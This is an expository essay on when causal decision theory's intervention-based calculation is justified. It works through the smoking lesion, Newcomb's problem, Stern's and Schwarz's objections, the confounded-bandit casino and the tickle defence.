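# When causal decision theory gives the right answer: the conditions for choosing by intervention

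## What does it mean to choose by intervention?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the option with the best expected causal consequences. Its chief rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that an agent should choose the option that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. On both views, the agent ranks its options by expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. One way to work out the causal answer is to treat the choice as an intervention, a change imposed on the world from outside, and use a causal model to calculate what would follow.

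Evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice in many everyday decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in either case, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives numbers for a similar case. The student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Evidential and causal decision theorists can both accept this, because studying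 is evidence that she will pass and also helps cause her to pass. They disagree when an option is evidence for something it does not help cause.

### Conditional probability and causal graphs

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A, or the share of cases with A in which B also holds. Conditioning on A means updating probabilities on learning that A is true, which can change the probabilities of A's causes as well as its effects. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss. The first toss does not influence the second, but it is evidence about the bias, which influences both. The bias is a common cause, meaning a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

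A table of conditional probabilities does not distinguish a correlation of this kind from one in which A produces B. A causal graph does. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, and the variables with arrows leading directly into X are the parents of X, its direct causes within the model. The graph is acyclic if no path of arrows returns to its start. The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the page. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, a graph with no arrow from X to Y carries the claim that X does not directly cause Y, and a graph made up only of ordinary arrows carries the further claim that no pair of its variables has a common cause outside the diagram. (A double-headed arrow marks a pair that does.)

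Each variable also has a rule that gives its value, or the probability of each value, from the values of its parents. Such a rule rarely covers everything, so modellers add an error term, which stands for the unmodelled causes of the variable and which they assume to be independent of the modelled ones. If the error terms are independent of one another too, the model satisfies the causal Markov condition: a variable, given its direct causes, is probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect. The probability of a complete assignment of values then breaks up into one factor for each variable, where pa stands for the values of that variable's parents:

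P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

### Observing a variable and setting it

The encyclopedia's entry on causal models uses a gas grill to explain interventions. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If a cook has pressed the igniter and sees a low flame, she can infer that the gas is low. But if she makes a low flame herself, by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match, she can't infer anything about the gas level from the flame. The meat comes out rare in both cases, because the flame's effects depend on it in the same way however it was produced.

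An intervention, do(A=a), sets a variable A to the value a from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. Every other mechanism in the model stays the same. On the graph, this removes only the arrows into A. Randomised trials aim to do the same thing. When a coin flip determines who takes a drug, patients' education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it.

The rule for computing the result has the name truncated factorisation. Drop the factor for A given its causes, keep all the others, and write a wherever A appears among the parents of another variable:

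P(all other variables | do(A=a)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except A, with A = a

The notation resembles conditional probability, but do(A=a) is not an event to which the original model assigns a probability. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the operation is defined only once someone has specified a causal graph, because probabilities alone do not determine it. If no arrow leads into A, there is nothing to cut, so setting A gives the same probabilities as observing it.

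The formulas for the two theories now differ by one symbol. Let o range over the possible outcomes, which include whatever the agent likes or dislikes about the act itself, and let U(o) be the utility of o.

Evidential expected utility of a = the sum over o of P(o | A=a) × U(o)

Causal expected utility of a = the sum over o of P(o | do(A=a)) × U(o)

Everitt and his co-authors show that evidential and causal decision theory differ in how they weight the possible hidden states of the world. A hidden state s may influence both the act a and the outcome o, but the act does not influence the state. Both theories average P(o | s, a), the probability of the outcome given the state and the act, over the possible states. Evidential decision theory weights each state by P(s | a), the probability the agent would assign to it on learning that it had done a. Causal decision theory weights each state by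 P(s), the probability the agent already assigns to it. Causal decision theorists think that an act under one's own control should not change one's beliefs about things it cannot affect. Evidentialists can answer that if an act is more common in some states than in others, performing it gives information about the state, whatever the causal connections are.

### The smoking example

In the standard example, which is invented, smoking is harmless, and a lesion that some people have from birth causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Tobacco companies promoted a similar idea in the 1950s, according to the textbook chapter, claiming that a genetic disposition explained why smokers had more cancer. Because smoking does cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with the same structure in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and an agent wonders whether to stroke a kitten.

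Suppose the lesion has probability 0.2. A person smokes with probability 0.8 if they have the lesion and 0.2 if they don't. Cancer has probability 0.6 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. The agent values smoking at +1 and cancer at −10. The graph has two arrows, one from the lesion to smoking and one from the lesion to cancer. For 1,000 people who fit these figures exactly, the numbers are as follows.

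| Group | People | Cases of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 160 | 96 |
| Lesion, abstains | 40 | 24 |
| No lesion, smokes | 160 | 16 |
| No lesion, abstains | 640 | 64 |

An agent who conditions on smoking looks at the 320 smokers. Half of them have the lesion, compared with a fifth of the whole population, and 112 of them (35%) get cancer. The evidential expected utility of smoking is therefore 1 − 10 × 0.35 = −2.5. Of the 680 abstainers, 40 have the lesion. In total, 88 of the abstainers (about 12.9%) get cancer, so abstaining has an expected utility of about −1.29. On these figures, the agent should abstain.

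An agent who intervenes drops the factor P(smoke | lesion) and keeps P(lesion) and P(cancer | lesion). The probability of the lesion stays at 0.2 whichever option the agent considers, so the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 for both. The expected utility is then 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1 for smoking and −10 × 0.2 = −2 for abstaining. This reverses the earlier ranking, and the difference is the one unit of pleasure that smoking provides.

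Most people accept the second ranking. If the agent has the lesion, smoking gives an expected −5 and abstaining −6. If it does not, the figures are 0 and −1. Smoking is better by one unit in either case, and the agent is already in one of these two cases. Abstaining would let the agent avoid evidence that it has the lesion, but would not change whether it has the lesion or how likely it is to get cancer. Giving up the pleasure of smoking therefore seems pointless to someone who cares about the illness and not about the evidence. Many defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker would feel the desire to smoke before choosing, and that this desire would already provide any evidence there was about the lesion. The agent in this example has no such evidence before it chooses.

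The encyclopedia's own example replaces the lesion with a potassium deficiency that leads someone called Cheryl to eat bananas and also gives her migraines. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20. Conditioning gives eating a banana a score of about −12 and not eating one about −2.4. Intervening gives −4.2 and −5.2, so once again eating scores higher by 1, the value of the banana.

The reversal depends on the graph. Suppose the observed figures stay the same, with 35% of smokers and 12.9% of abstainers falling ill, but smoking causes cancer directly and nothing causes both. No arrow leads into smoking, so intervening cuts nothing, and the causal expected utility is now −2.5 for smoking and about −1.29 for abstaining. The evidential ranking is the same on both graphs, but a causal decision theorist with these statistics has to know which graph is true before making a recommendation.

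### Newcomb's problem

Choosing by intervention seems sensible in the smoking example, but the puzzle that made it controversial came earlier. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. Some time earlier, a being with an excellent record of predicting such choices predicted what the agent would do. If the being expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it put the $1,000,000 inside. If it expected the agent to take both, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed when it chooses.

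| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time, whichever option the agent takes, and utility is proportional to money. Conditional on taking one box, the agent has a 0.99 probability of finding the million, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both boxes, the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who chooses by conditioning therefore takes one box.

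To calculate by intervention, the agent needs a graph, and a natural one has the same shape as the smoking example. The agent's state of mind before the forecast influences both the forecast and the later choice, and the forecast determines what is in the opaque box. Setting the choice cuts the arrow from the earlier state of mind, so for both options the probability that the million is in the box stays at p, the value the agent gave it beforehand. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is and however accurate the forecast is.

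The textbook chapter illustrates the appeal of this second answer with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent can work out her advice without hearing it. But people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers still argue over which consideration should decide the choice, though they agree that both calculations are correct applications of their formulas. An agent who finds it obvious to intervene in the smoking example may still be drawn to the other answer here.

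With these prizes, conditioning favours one box as soon as the forecast is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor need not be almost infallible. Everitt and his co-authors say more generally that such a problem arises whenever an act changes the probability of a state it does not causally affect, and that with high enough stakes the predictor need be only a little better than chance. They mention spouses who judge whether a partner will be faithful and employers who judge whether an employee will be honest.

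### How causal decision theory took shape

Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between two principles that philosophers had thought compatible. Dominance is the principle of choosing an option that is better in every state of the world, and it favours taking both boxes. Expected utility, as Richard Jeffrey formulated it in the 1960s, uses ordinary conditional probabilities and favours taking one box. Jeffrey's theory can be stated without mentioning causation, and Lewis observes at the start of *Causal decision theory* (1981) that this was part of its elegance.

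In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested the first repair, which was to weight each state by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain" instead of the conditional probability of S given A. These two probabilities can differ greatly. An agent who is confident that the opaque box is empty should also be confident that it would still be empty if she took it alone, however strongly one-boxing would count as evidence of the million. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed and published Stalnaker's suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They held that a person weighing a major decision ought to ask what would happen if she performed each act. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in achieving the agent's goals, and argued that the latter is genuine expected utility.

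Conditionals of this sort pose a problem when outcomes depend on chance. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be true neither that it would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails, so the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. In 1980, Brian Skyrms avoided this problem by dividing the factors in a decision into those the agent can influence and those it cannot. The agent calculates an act's expected utility under each full specification of the factors it cannot influence, then averages the results using its current probabilities for those specifications. In the smoking example, where the lesion is the only such factor, this gives 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1 for smoking and 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2 for abstaining, the same figures as before. Lewis's 1981 formula has the same form but averages over dependency hypotheses, which are complete hypotheses about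 how outcomes depend causally on the agent's options.

Glymour and Meek brought graphs into the debate in 1994 with *Conditioning and Intervening*, which applied a framework for inferring causes from statistics to Newcomb-like problems. Glymour had developed the framework with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Glymour and Meek thought that much of the dispute between the two camps was misplaced, and that it depended on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. They showed how to calculate the effect of such an action. Hitchcock (2016) took one lesson of the paper to be that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions, and extended the method to stranger situations with crystal balls and time travellers.

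These versions of CDT make the same recommendations when a case meets the background assumptions of each. The graphical version is especially useful for finding out when the theory works, because the modeller has to state the assumptions about which variables there are, which arrows join them, and which arrows the choice removes.

### The three conditions

The smoking example was straightforward because the story fixed a graph without loops, the model included everything the agent valued (the pleasure of smoking and the absence of cancer), and nobody was copying or predicting the agent's reasoning. Outside such stories, an agent has to check these things for itself. The case for choosing by P(outcome | do(A=a)) is secure when three conditions, drawn from different parts of the literature, hold.

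1. The agent knows the causal structure that links its options to their outcomes, and that structure is acyclic. The do-operation needs a graph to work on, and in an acyclic system of equations the values of the outside variables settle all the others, which a system with loops does not guarantee. This condition rules out cases in which the agent is mistaken or unsure about the arrows, and cases in which a variable is, through some chain of effects, among its own causes.

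2. Everything the agent cares about is a variable in the model or a function of such variables. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory makes the underlying point about expected utility in general: outcomes must include every relevant consideration, so that for an agent averse to risk, for instance, the risk an act creates has to be part of each of its outcomes. This condition rules out cases in which some of what the agent values lies outside the model, where the calculation assigns it no probability.

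3. Nothing else that bears on the outcome depends on the agent's decision procedure in a way that the causal model leaves out. Two machines that run the same program will reach the same decision even if no signal passes between them, and *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a theory that adds the output of the agent's decision algorithm to the model, as a logical fact that affects both the prediction and the choice. This condition rules out cases in which copies, simulations or forecasts of the agent's reasoning vary with what that reasoning yields, while the model treats them as fixed background to the act.

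## Is a choice an intervention?

The three conditions matter only if choosing is the kind of change that do(A=a) describes. In the smoking example, the calculation held the probability of the lesion at 0.2 by cutting the arrow from the lesion to smoking, but nothing lets an actual smoker cut that arrow. If an agent with the lesion decides to smoke, the lesion may well have helped cause the decision. A causal decision theorist therefore has to explain why an ordinary choice, which has causes like any other event, should count as an outside intervention.

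### One formula for both theories

Glymour and Meek proposed that causal and evidential decision theorists both calculate expected utility with ordinary conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey did, but disagree about which event to condition on. To represent an intervention in Newcomb's problem, we can add a variable I to the graph, with a single arrow from I to the choice. I has one value for each option, which forces the agent to take that option, and an idle value, which leaves the choice to its usual causes. Nothing in the graph influences I. Conditional on taking one box, the agent has a 0.99 probability of finding the million. Conditional on I forcing either choice, that probability is p, the probability the agent assigned beforehand, because I carries no information about the state of mind that the predictor read. The evidentialist's own formula then gives taking both boxes an expected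 payoff $1,000 higher than taking one.

If this is right, the two camps can agree about what rationality requires and disagree only about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, points out that Glymour and Meek take no stand on that question. They advise agents to follow the causal recommendation if they represent themselves as intervening, and the evidential one otherwise.

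Treating choices as interventions is attractive partly because it lets causal decision theorists accept a claim that sounds obvious. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), calls it a truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes only the opaque box expects to end up richer than someone who takes both, so two-boxers seem forced to reject the truism, and many of them say that the problem rewards irrationality. If the options are interventions, two-boxers can accept the truism, because intervening to take both boxes has the higher expected payoff.

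Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose do-notation section one used, endorsed the proposal, as did Hitchcock in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. According to Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, Hitchcock's theory departs from orthodox CDT only where the agent has foreknowledge, which is evidence about something its choice will affect, such as evidence from a crystal ball. To simplify, Hitchcock considered only hard interventions, which fix a variable outright, and set aside soft ones, which influence a variable while its usual causes still act on it. He also assumed that the agent is certain of a single causal model and that its probabilities match the model's.

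Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, gives the shared formula a more exact form. He distinguishes learning that A=a is true from learning that someone has made it true. To respond to the second kind of evidence, the agent takes each possible setting pa of the act's direct causes, finds the probability of the outcome given that setting and the act, and weights it by the probability the setting had already:

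P(o | do(A=a)) = the sum over pa of P(o | A=a, pa) × P(pa)

This calculation gave 0.2 for both options in the smoking example, where the lesion is the only direct cause of smoking. Everything on the right-hand side is an ordinary probability. Huber concludes that this version of CDT is a form of EDT in which the agent uses its total evidence, including the fact that it brings about the act by itself. An evidentialist can object to the last factor, P(pa), because weighting by it is right only if the act gives the agent no evidence about the act's causes, and the dispute is over whether this holds for an agent's own acts.

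### What an intervention needs

An intervention, in the technical sense, is possible only if the variable has a suitable cause. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, gives a medical example. People who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often, perhaps only because they care more about their health and exercise more. In a controlled experiment, however, the participants take the substance because the researchers pay them to. The payment is part of the error term for taking the substance and is independent of how much anyone cares about health.

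Schwarz's first objection is that a choice may have no cause that works like the payment. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor sometimes makes mistakes because it sees only imperfect signs of that disposition. The forecast then has an error term but the choice has none, so no event counts as an intervention on the choice. The agent still thinks about the boxes and picks. A robot may be in this position, and Schwarz observes that many people study decision theory because they want to program artificial agents. He thinks an adequate theory should not require an agent to have free will that is independent of prior causes.

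Even if this objection is right, anyone can still delete the factor for the choice, set the choice's value by hand and calculate the rest, and in an acyclic model the result is unique. But the calculation now describes what would happen if the agent chose differently while the background stayed the same, and the agent has no event of positive probability to condition on. Stern (2024) states in *The Chances of Choices* that anyone who treats interventions as merely hypothetical is using a kind of counterfactual supposition instead of Jeffrey's formula. The objection therefore weakens the claim that both camps share a formula more than it weakens CDT.

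Adding the wrong error term does not help. In Schwarz's second objection, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box or two, whatever its disposition. In an invented example with 1,000 agents, half are disposed to take one box and half to take both, and the predictor reads every disposition correctly. In each half, 490 agents act on their disposition, while fluctuations make five take one box and five take both.

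| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box from disposition | 490 | 0 |
| Take one box because of a fluctuation | 5 | 5 |
| Take both boxes from disposition | 0 | 490 |
| Take both boxes because of a fluctuation | 5 | 5 |

The forecast is right for 99% of the agents who take one box and 99% of those who take both. The fluctuations technically count as interventions because they break the correlation between choice and disposition. Conditioning on an intervention to take one box therefore means looking only at the ten agents in the second row, half of whom find the million. But these agents did not control the fluctuations, which did not even depend on what they believed or wanted. It would be odd to advise the other 980 agents based on what happens to agents whose muscles twitched.

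A natural repair is to treat the decision itself, the result of the agent's deliberation, as the error term. In *IDT again*, Schwarz doubts that this can work in Newcomb's problem. The agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever it decides. Its decision is then correlated with the causes the predictor used to make the forecast, and an error term must not be correlated with those causes. The repair is more likely to work with a cruder predictor. If the predictor used only the agent's age, and age didn't affect the agent's reasoning, the decision could be independent of everything the forecast was based on.

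Stern (2019) argues that whether an agent intervenes depends on the case. He holds that Newcomb's problem can be specified so that the agent should think it cannot intervene, or so that it should be unsure whether it can. Intervention is impossible if the forecast and the choice cannot differ, because an intervention would be an independent cause of the choice and would sometimes produce a mismatch. Stern still counts these versions as genuine decision problems, and concludes that a decision theory has to give advice in them, including to an agent that is only fairly confident of intervening.

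### Acts that change several things at once

An act can fail to be an intervention because of its effects as well as its causes. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) discusses what Pearl calls an atomic intervention, an action that forces one variable to take a certain value, regardless of that variable's other causes, and affects everything else only through the change in that variable.

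Their example has two variables, whether a man considers himself wealthy and whether he is happy. Suppose someone gives him a large sum of money and tells him it is stolen. If he does not care how he becomes wealthy, this is an atomic intervention on his wealth. If he is more typical, knowing that the money is stolen affects his happiness directly, so the action is not an intervention on either variable alone. If feeling wealthy adds 10 units of happiness and guilt about the theft takes away 15, an agent who models accepting the money as do(wealthy) will expect to gain 10 units but will lose 5.

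Heckerman and Shachter argue that defining causation in terms of interventions is circular, because recognising an intervention already requires some causal knowledge. For example, to tell whether the gift is an atomic intervention on wealth, one must first know whether it directly causes a change in happiness.

They also describe a doctor who recommends a treatment. In their model, the recommendation can affect recovery only through whether the patient takes the treatment, so there is no side route like the one through guilt. But some patients take the treatment whatever the doctor says, some never take it, and a few do the opposite of what the doctor recommends. The recommendation therefore does not set the variable "takes the treatment", and a doctor who calculated with do(takes the treatment) would be evaluating an unavailable option.

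Giving the decision its own variable, with an arrow to each thing it directly affects, solves the problem in both cases. Accepting the stolen money then has one arrow to wealth and another to happiness, and recommending the treatment has an arrow to taking it, though the recommendation influences only some patients. Heckerman and Shachter build this into their framework, where decision variables need not be atomic interventions on other variables. Causal decision theorists can do the same without changing their theory, as long as they describe the options carefully.

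### Independence in the graph and in the agent's beliefs

Suppose the agent's decision variable has no modelled causes. The causal Markov condition then makes the decision independent of everything it does not affect. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern argues that it does not follow that the agent must treat the decision as uninformative about those things. The inference can fail when the agent has foreknowledge. It can also fail without foreknowledge, because the condition constrains objective probabilities (chances) and leaves open what an agent unsure of those chances should believe.

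He illustrates this with two meteorologists. One is a pessimist, who puts the chance of rain in New Orleans on 31 July at 0.8 and the chance of bad air in Shanghai that day also at 0.8. The other is an optimist, who puts both chances at 0.4. Each treats the two events as independent, and you are certain that neither causes the other and that they have no common cause. You know that one forecaster is right about both chances, and you have no idea which. Your probability for bad air in Shanghai is therefore 0.6. On the day, you look out of the window in New Orleans and see rain. Rain was twice as likely on the pessimist's figures, so your confidence in the pessimist should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and your probability for bad air rises with it:

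2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67

The rain is evidence about Shanghai although the two are causally unconnected. Your own choice can be evidence in the same way. If you are unsure which chances are correct, and the candidates differ both over how likely you are to choose an option and over some state of the world you cannot affect, then choosing that option is evidence about that state, even if your choice is an intervention in every candidate model. Schwarz's third objection depends on this fact. Such evidence does not arise in Hitchcock's examples because he assumes a single known model.

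Stern argues that the independence of the two chances in both forecasts is good reason to think the weather in the two cities has no hidden common cause. He adds that the example works as well with a World Cup result in place of the air in Shanghai. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu seem to recommend keeping the two sets of chances separate instead of averaging them into one. Stern agrees that this is sometimes reasonable but denies that it is required. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed may surely give heads a probability of 0.75.

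He then asks what would close the gap. Independence survives averaging if every candidate gives the option the same chance. Call this chance c, let αᵢ be the agent's confidence in candidate i, and let y be something the option does not affect. The Markov condition says that candidate i gives the option and y together a probability of c × Pᵢ(y), so that

P(option | y) = (the sum over i of αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(y)) ÷ (the sum over i of αᵢ × Pᵢ(y)) = c

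Learning y leaves the option's probability at c, and since independence is symmetric, the option is no evidence about y either. An agent meets this requirement if it is certain of the chance that it will choose each option, a condition Stern calls chance transparency. He also considers a stronger condition, chance indifference, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, such as 0.5 each when there are two. He argues that the stronger condition has the advantage of also dealing with foreknowledge.

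Both conditions are hard to meet. Few people know the exact chance that they will give in to a temptation, and someone who has smoked for thirty years is more likely to accept a cigarette than to refuse it. Stern accepts that upbringing, genes and personality make people more likely to choose some options. He says that readers who find his conditions too demanding may have the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations, and he does not mind if his work leads to one.

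### The deliberating agent's point of view

Stern sets out an interventionist reply, on behalf of the two-boxer, that does not require agents to be free of prior causes. The two-boxer can admit that she is probably not intervening, since the predictor is reliable and she has no reason to think herself an exception. But she can add that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the model, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She should therefore consider only the possibilities in which she is intervening, and choose what is best in those.

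A related idea, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1929, is that agents treat their choices as up to them while they are deliberating. From that point of view, a choice is not evidence about anything the agent takes to be already settled, even if an onlooker could use it as evidence. David Velleman, James Joyce, and Yang Liu and Huw Price have since argued for versions of this idea.

A deliberating agent plausibly has to regard its choice as open, since someone who was already certain of taking both boxes would have little left to decide. But an agent can be wholly undecided between the boxes and still be sure that the forecast will match whatever it decides, so regarding a choice as open doesn't require regarding it as independent of the forecast. To get from openness to independence, the two-boxer needs a further premise about which facts a rational agent may use, and evidentialists reject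 that premise. Her reply also commits her to the awkward conclusion that an agent facing a very good predictor should be confident that it is not making a genuine choice.

### Causal decision theory without interventions

Schwarz's own answer in 2017 was to do without interventions. Skyrms's and Lewis's versions of CDT already recommend taking both boxes without cutting any arrow, because they weight the hypotheses that the opaque box is empty and that it is full by their present probabilities. Schwarz suggested that causal models could serve as the hypotheses, which would keep the graphs useful and make interventions redundant.

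Schwarz partly withdrew this in *IDT again*. If a model gives the full box a probability of 1, the box is full whatever the predictor forecast, and the arrow from the forecast to the contents makes no difference to any probability. Causal modellers usually accept the Minimality Condition, which rules out such unnecessary arrows. If the model instead lets the contents depend on the forecast, taking one box becomes evidence for the million again, unless the modeller builds the direction of causation into the conditional probabilities by hand. Schwarz ended up more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory. That doubt does not affect Lewis's theory, which never relied on such models, but anyone who wants to work with orthodox graphs cannot easily do without interventions.

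An agent can use a graph to choose even if its choice has causes. The variable it sets must be its own decision, with arrows to everything the decision directly affects, and the agent must leave the probability of everything else unchanged. In a randomised trial, the experimenters assign the treatment independently of the other causes in the model. An agent may likewise have grounds to think that its decision arises independently of the other causes, and that its own beliefs reflect this independence, in which case EDT and CDT agree. Without such grounds, holding the other probabilities fixed is a principle about how to choose, which a causal decision theorist accepts and an evidentialist need not. A smoker who knows that the lesion had no influence on her decision can use the earlier figures, −1 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, on either theory. If the lesion may have had some influence,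 she can use them only as a causal decision theorist.

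## What must the agent know about itself before ignoring the causes of its choice?

A smoker who cuts the arrow from the lesion to her decision stops treating the decision as evidence about the lesion. She may have other evidence about the lesion, such as a strong craving for cigarettes, and cutting the arrow gives her no reason to ignore it. An intervention doesn't change the probabilities of the choice's causes, so the agent has to update them on its other evidence first. An agent that ignores what it knows about its own inclinations can do much worse than necessary.

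### The casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time, whoever is playing. Without realising it, sober gamblers go to M1 when the lights are off and to M2 when they are blinking, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The casino knows this, and its machines have sensors that detect drunkenness. It sets the chances of winning as follows.

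| Gambler | Lights | Natural pick | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally likely. Gamblers who naturally pick M1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, so they win (10% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 15% of the time. Those who naturally pick M2 also win 15% of the time. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30%. To check this, state inspectors pay gamblers from the floor to play a machine chosen at random. These gamblers win (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%) ÷ 4 = 30% of the time on M1 and also 30% on M2, so the casino passes the inspection.

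Neither figure helps a gambler choose a machine, because both machines appear to have a 15% chance of winning if she conditions on her pick, and 30% if she intervenes without considering her inclination. But if she notices that she is about to play M1, her situation must be the one in the first or last row of the table. M2 wins 50% or 40% of the time in those rows, so switching gives her a 45% chance of winning. If she notices that she is about to play M2, switching to M1 also gives her 45%. She doesn't need to know whether she is drunk, or that the lights have any effect on her. A gambler who knew both facts would make the same picks and win just as often.

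The right rule therefore conditions on the inclination and then intervenes on the choice. Let i be the inclination, and let u range over the possible states of its hidden causes, which here are drunkenness and the lights:

P(o | do(A=a), i) = the sum over u of P(u | i) × P(o | a, u)

In the graph, arrows run from the hidden causes to the inclination and to the result of the play, and from the inclination to the choice. The intervention removes only the arrow from the inclination to the choice, so the inclination is still evidence about the hidden causes. CDT already allows for this, because the current probabilities it uses should reflect whatever the agent has learned about itself.

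Bareinboim and colleagues tested the rule in 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 plays each. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the inclination ended each run about 150 wins behind a player who always chose the better machine, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. An algorithm that kept track of the inclination ended about 11 wins behind, and one that also started with the records of ordinary gamblers ended about one win behind.

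In a second set of payouts, natural picks win more often on M1 (40% against 15%), and random picks win more often on M2 (37.5% against 35%). Again, neither comparison identifies the better machine for every gambler. According to the payout table, a gambler who leans towards M1 wins 60% of the time if she switches and 40% if she stays. One who leans towards M2 wins 30% of the time if she switches and 15% if she stays.

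With two machines, an observer can work out the value of switching without seeing the payout table. In the original casino, a random pick matches the gambler's inclination half of the time, so the 30% win rate for random picks is the average of the 15% rate for natural picks and the rate for switching, which must be 45%. With more machines, this calculation gives only the average rate for the alternatives. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, describe a casino with four machines, where natural picks win 20% of the time and random picks 40%. The three machines a gambler is not drawn to must win about 47% of the time on average, but an observer can't tell from this that their individual rates are 60%, 50% and 30%. To find the best machine, the gambler can note her inclination before each play, pick a machine at random and keep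 separate records for each inclination.

Self-knowledge changes the ranking in the casino because the hidden causes affect which machine is better. In the smoking example, smoking is better by one unit whether or not the agent has the lesion, so a causal decision theorist who discovers a craving should become more worried about cancer but still smoke. For an evidentialist, discovering the craving can change the recommendation.

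### Knowing one's own desires

Suppose the lesion encourages smoking only by producing a desire to smoke. Of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion, and 160 of these feel the desire. Another 160 feel it without having the lesion. Suppose also that a tenth of people act against their desire for reasons unrelated to the lesion.

| Group | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Desire, lesion | 144 | 16 |
| Desire, no lesion | 144 | 16 |
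| No desire, lesion | 4 | 36 |
| No desire, no lesion | 64 | 576 |

In the whole population, about 42% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 8% of abstainers. But among people who feel the desire, exactly half of the smokers and half of the abstainers have the lesion. If someone knows she feels the desire, her probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 whether or not she smokes. An ordinary evidential calculation gives smoking an expected utility of 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 and abstaining −3.5, so EDT now recommends smoking too.

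This is the tickle defence of EDT, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The name comes from a variation on Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in a finger whenever the million is in the opaque box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. Eells argued that a rational agent always has something similar available, a "metatickle", which is a description of its own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can influence what a rational agent does only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the agent believes this.

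Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning step by step. Let T be the description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act. Given T, the presence of C makes no difference to how likely the act is:

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

An agent that knows its own mental states is certain of T, so for this agent P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the act is no evidence about C, and therefore none about the cancer, which is connected to the act only through C. The same reasoning leads an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor's only evidence is the agent's beliefs and desires.

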